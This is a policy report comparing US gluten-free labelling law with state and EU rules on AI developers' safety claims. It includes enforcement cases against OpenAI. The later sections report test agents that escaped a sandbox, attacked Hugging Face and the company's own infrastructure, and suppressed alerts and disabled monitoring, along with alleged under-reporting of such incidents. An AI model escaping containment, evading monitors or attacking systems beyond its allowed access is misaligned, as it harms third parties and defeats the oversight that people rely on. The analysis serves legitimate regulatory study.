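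The available results don't allow a fair comparison between Argentina and the United States. The large surveys come from other countries, and a food with 15 ppm of gluten would violate Argentina's limit but meet the American one. A fair study would buy the same kinds of food in both countries, test them with the same ELISA and apply one limit. Even then, any advantage for Argentina might come from its stricter limit rather than its testing.

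### Restaurants

FDA's rule covers packaged food and does not bind restaurant menus. Popping and colleagues cite a systematic review in which 4.66 percent of supposedly gluten-free meals from restaurants and other food services were over 20 ppm, and they contrast this with FDA's compliance rate of over 99.5 percent. Thompson and Simpson found a rate of 5.1 percent in packaged food, which weakens that contrast.

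Individual studies vary as widely as the national surveys do. *Analysis of Gluten Content in Gluten-Free Pizza from Certified Take-Away Pizza Restaurants* covers 28 certified restaurants in Turin. None of the 56 samples was over the limit, and the highest contained 10 ppm. The same paper cites a survey of 25 bakeries in Brasilia in which 28 of 130 products (21.5 percent) failed.

In Melbourne, 9 of 158 samples (5.7 percent) contained more than 20 ppm of gluten. Australia has a stricter standard, under which food labeled gluten-free must contain no detectable gluten. Fourteen of the samples (8.9 percent) failed that standard.

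Testing also suits kitchens less well than factories. A cook may use the same counter for wheat pasta and gluten-free pasta, and change the recipe the next day. Popping and colleagues argue that preventing contamination there is more useful than occasionally testing a finished meal. The Turin result fits this view, but those restaurants had sought certification, so they may have been unusually careful.

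### High compliance without compulsory tests

Almost everything in FDA's survey passed, but many makers test their products even though FDA doesn't require it, so the result doesn't show that their claims would be reliable without testing. FDA expected voluntary testing when it estimated the cost of the rule. The three main certifiers all required tests, and one of them, the Gluten-Free Certification Organization, said that it covered about 26 percent of the gluten-free market in 2013.

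An example with invented numbers shows how much this could hide. Suppose that 80 percent of products come from makers who test, and that 0.1 percent of those products are over the limit. If the overall failure rate is 0.4 percent, the rate among untested products must be:

(0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1) ÷ 0.2 = 1.6 percent

That is 16 times the rate for tested products. If the overall rate is 2.2 percent, the top of the confidence interval, the rate for untested products is 10.6 percent. The survey is consistent with either rate, and also with untested products complying as often as tested ones, because FDA published a single compliance rate for all the products.

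Makers also decide whether to use the label at all. A bakery that suspects it can't keep wheat flour out of its cookies may leave "gluten-free" off the package, so labelled foods come disproportionately from companies that expect to pass. This is a benefit of a voluntary label, and Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that it can be large. Gluten Free Watchdog's tests do not show this benefit. *Gluten levels in products NOT labeled gluten-free* reports that about 5 percent of foods failed with or without the label, but the group warns that it tested different kinds of food in the two categories.

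To learn whether untested claims are reliable, researchers would have to ask the makers of a random sample of products whether and how they test, then compare failure rates. None of the American surveys did this. They support only the narrower conclusion that a voluntary label with a clear legal limit, a good deal of private testing and some government checks can be right at least 95 percent of the time. Even at a 1 percent failure rate, someone who eats several labelled foods a day could eat a contaminated one every month or two.

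### What patients are asking for

The main patient campaigns of 2026 are about ingredient lists, not compulsory testing. In its petition, Celiac Journey asks FDA to require labels to name every gluten source, add gluten to its compliance policy on allergens, and count oats as a gluten-containing grain.

FDA responded in January 2026 with 13 questions for the public. They cover reactions to rye and barley, contamination of oats, ingredients whose names don't reveal their source, and how people with celiac disease shop. FDA did not ask whether makers of gluten-free food test it. The agency was somewhat sceptical of the petition. Its review suggested that the gluten source of most ingredients is already clear, and it did not know whether companies ever use barley or rye in flavourings or colourings without naming them.

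In a March 2026 survey by two non-profits, Celiac Journey and Beyond Celiac, 99 percent of nearly 2,000 respondents wanted labels to identify barley and rye, according to Mondello's article for Allergic Living. The respondents came from the celiac community, so the survey is good evidence that patients want this labelling, but it doesn't measure how often gluten is hidden. The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America (AAFA, 2026) also supported mandatory labelling. Industry groups and certifiers broadly welcomed FDA's request, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Why the FDA is revisiting gluten disclosure* (2026).

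The Celiac Disease Foundation asked FDA in its comments to keep the 20 ppm limit and the current treatment of oats. It wants barley and rye to have the same labelling requirements as major allergens, and standard wording for warnings such as "may contain wheat", which are now voluntary. If FDA makes these warnings compulsory, the foundation wants them required when a serving could contain 4 milligrams or more of gluten from cross-contact.

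That dose is sometimes less strict than the gluten-free limit. A 200-gram plate of pasta reaches 4 milligrams at 20 ppm, but a 40-gram slice of bread reaches it only at 100 ppm. A slice at 80 ppm would need no warning, though the bread could not be labeled gluten-free.

Congress could go further than FDA, which has no authority to add to the list of major allergens. The *Celiac Safety Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would add the gluten-containing grains to that list. *Rep. Luna Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Require Clear Gluten Labeling* (Office of Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, 2026) describes a separate bill that would add barley, rye and oats. Besides improving ingredient lists, either change would require makers to control barley and rye as they now control wheat, because FDA's factory rules on allergen cross-contact apply only to major allergens. FDA could also order a recall over undeclared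 rye if serious harm was probable, which it can't normally do today.

FDA does not appear to have proposed a rule since it asked its questions. It extended the comment deadline by 30 days, to 22 April, after a request for more time, and was still reviewing the comments in early June. The Celiac Safety Act had not passed by the autumn, and the Celiac Disease Foundation and other groups asked supporters to call their representatives about it on 17 November.

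## What does the law already require of AI developers' safety claims?

California was the first US state to regulate what developers of the most capable AI models publish about catastrophic harm. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to explain how they manage the risk of such harm. It forbids them to mislead the public about that risk but lets them choose which tests to run.

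Like the gluten-free rule, SB 53 mainly regulates claims. A bakery may sell wheat bread as long as it doesn't label it gluten-free. Under SB 53, a developer may release a dangerous model if it has described the model truthfully, unless its own safety framework forbids the release.

### Who must comply

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to large developers.

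Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in the act. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
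- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes most everyday harms. If a company falsely advertises that its chatbot gives sound medical advice, SB 53 does not apply, although general consumer law may.

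### What developers must disclose

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards the developer applies;
- the use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

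Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the redactions where they can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

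Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

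Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on these incidents, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. The incident reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law. As a result, outsiders will rarely be able to match an AI incident with a particular system card. A food recall notice, by contrast, names the product, the company and the lot number, so shoppers can check whether it covers a box they bought.

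### Does the act require testing?

SB 53 doesn't require any particular test or any outside evaluator. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill passed, explains that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, but a company could presumably write that it uses none. It would then have to disclose in its transparency report that no third parties were involved.

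The act is stricter than the gluten-free rule in one respect, because a large developer must keep the promises in its own framework. If the developer promises a biological-weapons test before every release, skipping the test is a violation even if the model turns out to be harmless. Food law did not similarly make it a violation for General Mills to leave the Cheerios untested.

Holding developers to their own promises rewards vagueness, because breaking a promise to run a named test and withhold any model above a certain score is much more obvious than breaking a promise to "assess models appropriately." A developer can also weaken a precise promise later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

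*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. The act gives no agency a general power to write rules on this, so the level required may depend on which frameworks the state's Attorney General, who enforces the act, is willing to challenge in court.

### False statements made in good faith

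A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer must also not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban appears to cover a blog post or an executive's interview as well as a system card, because its text is not limited to the documents that the act requires.

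The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. A company that declared a model safe without examining it would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable, so the exemption gives developers some incentive to test. However, the act does not define "reasonable" or specify how much evidence is enough.

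Suppose a developer runs a competent evaluation, finds that its model gives little help to people trying to make weapons, and publishes that finding. Six months later, outside researchers find a way to prompt the model into giving far more help. The original claim was false, but SB 53 probably wouldn't penalize the developer for it. GF Blends similarly relied on certified flour, but its baking mixes were still misbranded.

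There is a reasonable case for treating AI developers differently from bakers, because a baker can compare a test result with a legal limit, while a developer has to judge what its results mean for the risk of a disaster that has never happened. If the law punished every honest mistake, developers would probably publish as little as they could and hedge what they did publish.

A drawback of the exemption is that SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to correct a safety claim that was reasonable when made, even if new evidence contradicts it. A false food label, by contrast, is always a violation to correct. A developer that repeated the claim after seeing the new evidence would probably lose the exemption's protection.

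The exemption also covers only statements. The act separately penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, with no good-faith defence. A company that skips a promised test by mistake and reports in good faith that it ran it might escape a penalty for the report, but not for skipping the test.

A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The ban on false statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty section does not mention them.

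SB 53 gives officials no power to inspect a developer's premises, demand its test records or test a model. The Attorney General would have to use powers from other laws or wait for someone to come forward. To encourage reports, the act protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger. This group is small, but it includes the people most likely to know that a system card is wrong.

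### What legislators removed

The committee's analysis traces SB 53 to SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training, independent audits and the ability to shut a model down, and it would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused harm, the developer could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence.

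Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whatever their use, and could give the public "a false sense of security". He then commissioned an expert group, whose 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The new bill was much narrower from the start, and legislators weakened it further before it passed:

| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final act |
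|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| False statements made reasonably and in good faith | No exemption | Exempt |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Contractors who report violations | Protected as whistleblowers | Not protected |

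The last change matters because developers often hire outsiders to attack a model to find its weaknesses. Those outsiders may know as much about a false safety claim as the company's own staff.

The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion. For the larger company, bad publicity is probably a greater deterrent than the fine, unless the Attorney General can prove many violations at once.

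The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected that a company could owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error", and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill. It argued that without a legal requirement, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

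### SB 53 and the gluten-free rule compared

| | Gluten-free rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the term? | FDA, with a 20 ppm limit and conditions on ingredients | The act defines catastrophic risk, but each developer sets its own thresholds |
| Is the claim voluntary? | Yes | No for large developers, though they choose much of the content |
| Is there a duty to test? | No | Only if the developer's own framework promises a test |
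| What fault is necessary? | None; an honest mistake is still a violation | The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Can officials inspect? | Yes, FDA inspects factories and samples food | The act gives no such power |
| What is the penalty? | Seizure, injunction or prosecution, with up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine for a first offence without intent to defraud | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
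| Who may sue? | Government under the food statute; consumers and competitors under other laws | Only the Attorney General for the penalty; employees over retaliation |

The biggest difference is who defines the term. Suppose two developers use the same test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, but one sets its danger threshold at 30 percent and the other at 60. If the second developer's model scores 45 percent, it can truthfully report that the model is below its threshold. A reader would have to compare the two frameworks to learn that the first developer would treat the same score as dangerous.

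California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to more than 50 casualties, an outcome that a laboratory cannot measure in a model, so each developer must decide which test score corresponds to it. Food manufacturers similarly had to decide what "gluten-free" meant before FDA defined it.

Because disclosure is compulsory, a large AI developer has to publish its assessments even if its testing is poor, whereas a bakery that doubts its controls can leave "gluten-free" off the label. The public therefore learns about the weaker AI companies too, but has less reason to assume that a company publishing a claim is confident of meeting a standard.

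### New York and Illinois

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The speed of change is a good argument against writing one test into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring a test that regulators update, as they do in other fields.

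New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March she signed amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

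New York allows only 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident. It also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office could in principle do some of what FDA did for gluten by deciding how specific a framework has to be.

Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Developers must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

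The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The bill contains the same ban on false statements as SB 53, with the same good-faith exemption, and creates no right for private parties to sue.

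An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including whether it has followed its own framework. The audit does not require a new test of the model, and a developer with lax thresholds could pass. BRCGS, the private food certification scheme, also audits a company's system, but it requires at least one laboratory test a year. The Illinois audit should still catch a developer that falsely claims to have run tests. California has no routine way to discover such claims.

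### The European Union

European law comes closer to a general duty to test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Developers may do the evaluation themselves.

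These EU duties begin at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold as of May 2026 and about fifteen more that exceeded only the EU's. Both counts are rough because many developers do not publish how much computing they used.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet the obligations. Companies that sign it commit to outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. Industry argued that this commitment went beyond what the AI Act requires. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chaired one of the code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

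Article 92 of the AI Act also allows the European Commission to run its own evaluation of a model and to request access for that purpose. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The reasonable-basis rule for advertising

An older US rule requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, set out the rule in a 1972 decision about a Pfizer sunburn remedy and in a 1983 policy statement on advertising substantiation. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of proof, as in "tests show", the advertiser must have at least that level of proof.

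In other cases, the FTC weighs the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts would consider reasonable. Under the FTC's doctrine, an advertiser with no evidence has deceived consumers even if its claim is true, whereas a cracker maker that never tests still complies with the gluten-free rule if its crackers contain less than 20 ppm of gluten.

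The FTC has applied this doctrine to AI. In April 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98 percent accuracy without adequate support. Independent testing had found the tool 53 percent accurate on general text. Workado settled, and the FTC's order bars it from making claims about such products' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

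A claim that a model poses little catastrophic risk would be harder to challenge than an accuracy figure. The FTC would also have to show that the claim was likely to influence consumers. That is plausible for a claim in an advertisement but less so for one deep in a system card written for researchers and regulators. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates an order.

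### Federal legislation and preemption

Congress has not passed a federal equivalent of SB 53. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some federal funding at risk for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt, or override, such laws with a light national framework.

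The administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able, in April 2026, to find software vulnerabilities on a large scale. According to CSIS, a June executive order invited, but did not require, developers to give the government access to models before release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements to evaluate unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These evaluations could give officials an independent check on a developer's claims, but they depend on the developer's consent.

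A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would set up a federal framework and, for three years, preempt state laws that specifically regulate AI-model development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced it. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a separate framework. Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that any federal law must replace the state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written after the midterm elections, points out that a bill would also have to survive a veto from an administration that favours light regulation.

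SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a broad enough federal bill could remove California's ban on misleading safety claims without replacing it. FDA's gluten-free rule also overrides stricter state definitions, but it set a national definition that FDA enforces.

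## What has happened when AI safety claims were challenged?

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over a much more serious incident, but relied on laws older than SB 53. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on either accusation, though OpenAI has acknowledged some of the underlying facts.

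### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. A model in that category may be able to help someone do serious damage by hacking.

The framework requires extra safeguards for such models, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that the framework did not require the safeguards for this model.

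The two sides disagree about when the requirement applies:

- On the Midas Project's reading, a model needs the safeguards if it reaches the high category for cybersecurity.
- On OpenAI's reading, a model needs them only if it reaches that category "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

Nobody disputes that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the high category. If the Midas Project reads OpenAI's framework correctly and the safeguards were missing, OpenAI broke the framework. Under OpenAI's own reading, whether it did depends on how autonomous the model was.

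OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the new model's system card. Clarifying it there is fine if the framework always meant what OpenAI says it meant. If the system card narrowed the promise, OpenAI should have published a revised framework with its reasons, as SB 53 requires within 30 days of a material change. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the original text was clear and that OpenAI had neither followed it nor updated it before the release.

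OpenAI said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, which measure a related ability, and that its internal experts agreed. But it also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove the model lacked it, and pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. This is some evidence of long-range autonomy but not proof, because a model can beat all its rivals and still be unable to work alone for long. If neither side can measure autonomy, the outcome depends on whether OpenAI has to prove that the model lacks it or critics have to prove that the model has it, and the dispute as reported doesn't settle that.

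OpenAI could cite its belief in its own reading of the framework to claim SB 53's good-faith exemption against a charge of misleading the public, but not against a charge of failing to follow it. A court would have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 does not specify whether this applies to safety frameworks.

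The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced a finding or penalty since. FDA can settle a similar argument about food by publishing an answer, as it did for malt extract. No California agency has a general power to settle arguments about safety frameworks this way, so the meaning of OpenAI's promise may stay unsettled unless the attorney general sues.

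Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires companies to do little more than follow a framework they wrote themselves and can change. The criticism is reasonable if OpenAI did break its framework. But a successful complaint would have limited effect, since OpenAI could lawfully write its preferred interpretation into the next version.

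### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models by running them as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a test environment isolated from the internet, but hundreds of them reached the internet. For about two and a half days, they attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

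Hugging Face concluded that the agents had probably been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. In a report on 26 August, it acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI and the state therefore agree that the agents escaped and attacked another company, but disagree about whether OpenAI had taken adequate precautions and described them honestly.

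OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The attack was conspicuous, if the figures in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) are right. This AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint reports about 17,600 hostile actions, nearly five a minute for two and a half days. It also reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

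### Why SB 53 was said not to cover the attack

California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the act, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody appears to have been hurt, which probably explains the state's position.

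That leaves the act's exception for a model that deceives its developer, which applies only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. An attempt to steal test answers is far less serious than the catastrophes the act describes. But hundreds of agents attacking a company without their developer's knowledge might be good evidence that something worse could happen. A lawyer could make a decent argument for reporting the incident under this provision, although the state evidently did not think it qualified.

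SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its safety framework and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not an incident is reportable. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. If that is true, OpenAI may have violated the act before the agents attacked anyone.

In August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53 by amending it "to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the act before it passed. Pho reported that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier SB 1047 instead. That bill's independent audits might have revealed a weak sandbox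 or poor monitoring, but only if the auditors had looked at how OpenAI contained its experiments.

### California's investigation

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) states that the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

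Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the lawsuit. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so.

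Bonta says OpenAI told his office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. If both figures count the same kind of event, at least 53 of them, or about two-thirds, had not been disclosed.

The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each incident was. Eighty escapes in a few hundred tests would be far worse than 80 in several million, most of them brief and harmless. FDA's survey of gluten-free food, by contrast, reported the number of samples as well as the number of failures. Still, the figure indicates that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated accident. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign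 government databases containing health information.

### Which assurances the state calls misleading

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The introduction to his complaint describes several public assurances and sets out why he considers them misleading:

| OpenAI's assurance, as Bonta describes it | What he alleges |
|---|---|
| Experiments took place under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
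| OpenAI monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face |
| Its sandboxes could stop models from breaking out and doing damage | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable environment |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed the protections in its public models during experiments and training |

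The second accusation looks strongest because it rests partly on OpenAI's own account of how it found out. The fourth is weaker on its own, because a developer may have good reason to remove the safeguards that would make a model refuse when testing how dangerous it could be. But removing them makes the sandbox and the monitoring more important, so the fourth accusation strengthens the others.

A court will also need to look at what OpenAI said. "Robust monitoring" is vague, and a company could argue that its monitoring was robust by industry standards. A promise that someone would watch every test continuously would be easier to prove false. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor their tests, or on written instructions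 to restrain the models. If so, weak oversight may be common, but a reader who saw the word "robust" would probably still have expected something better.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. Boone (2026) reported this response for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The response is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that OpenAI is uniquely careless, but it does little to answer the charge of deception, since other companies' problems don't make OpenAI's earlier assurances true.

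The reports OpenAI published after the attack gave Bonta further evidence. In early October the company disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In November it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A company that fears such findings will be used against it in a lawsuit has a reason to publish fewer. But the state says that OpenAI disclosed only a third of its incidents even before the suit, so voluntary disclosure was not fully informing the public.

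### Older laws instead of SB 53

Bonta's suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public-nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint's title page cites only these two laws, and its introduction does not mention SB 53. The state could in principle cite a violation of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but Xinhua and Boone describe no such claim.

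The older laws have some advantages for the state. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta does not have to connect a misleading statement to catastrophic risk or prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. He can also ask the court to order the company to change its behaviour, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines. He is seeking orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, as well as civil penalties, restitution and the surrender of any profits.

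Only the deception claim resembles a dispute over a food label, because the nuisance claim does not depend on a false statement. At a press conference, Bonta summarised the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). On that view, OpenAI could be liable even if it had openly admitted that its sandbox was weak.

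Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Nothing significant appears to have happened in court since then.

Florida sued OpenAI before California did. It filed suit on 1 June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, including self-harm and violence, and Florida accuses the company of falsely assuring them that the product was safe. Four of the ten counts allege deceptive or unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, and others treat ChatGPT as a defective product. By November, at least eight states had sued over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. Most of that harm falls outside SB 53's definition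 of catastrophic risk.

### How the cases compare with a food recall

The 2015 Cheerios recall is a useful comparison because it also began with an accident that the company had not noticed:

| | Cheerios | GPT-5.3-Codex | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the problem? | People who reported feeling ill | A watchdog group | The company under attack |
| How soon? | Complaints began in September, up to two months after the plant lost rail service | Within about a week of release | Within days, though Bonta says there were signs weeks earlier |
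| Could the authority obtain and test the product? | Yes, FDA tested 36 samples | Yes, but testing could not show what the framework meant | Not without OpenAI's cooperation or a court order |
| What could the company still undo? | It could recall boxes that nobody had eaten | It could add safeguards or withdraw the model | It could repair its sandbox but not reverse the intrusion |

The Midas Project found the violation it alleged by comparing a company's promise with other information from the same company. Gluten Free Watchdog finds barley malt in food labelled gluten-free in much the same way. This method takes little time or money, but it only catches problems visible in published documents, and nobody could have discovered the weakness of OpenAI's sandbox by reading the company's system cards.

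Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim and was able to investigate. Outsiders may have no reason to complain if an agent escapes and does nothing conspicuous, and they will have none if it damages only OpenAI's own systems. Some food problems also draw no complaints, but FDA can find some of them by sampling food on its own initiative. California has no similar programme for AI experiments, and it learned about most of the 80 incidents only because it was already investigating one of them.

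The public learned of the attack fairly quickly, but Bonta didn't sue until 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. That isn't slow for a complex lawsuit, and the warning letter to Popsalot over contaminated popcorn took about three months. However, OpenAI could run many more experiments in four months, and the state had no order requiring it to run them differently.

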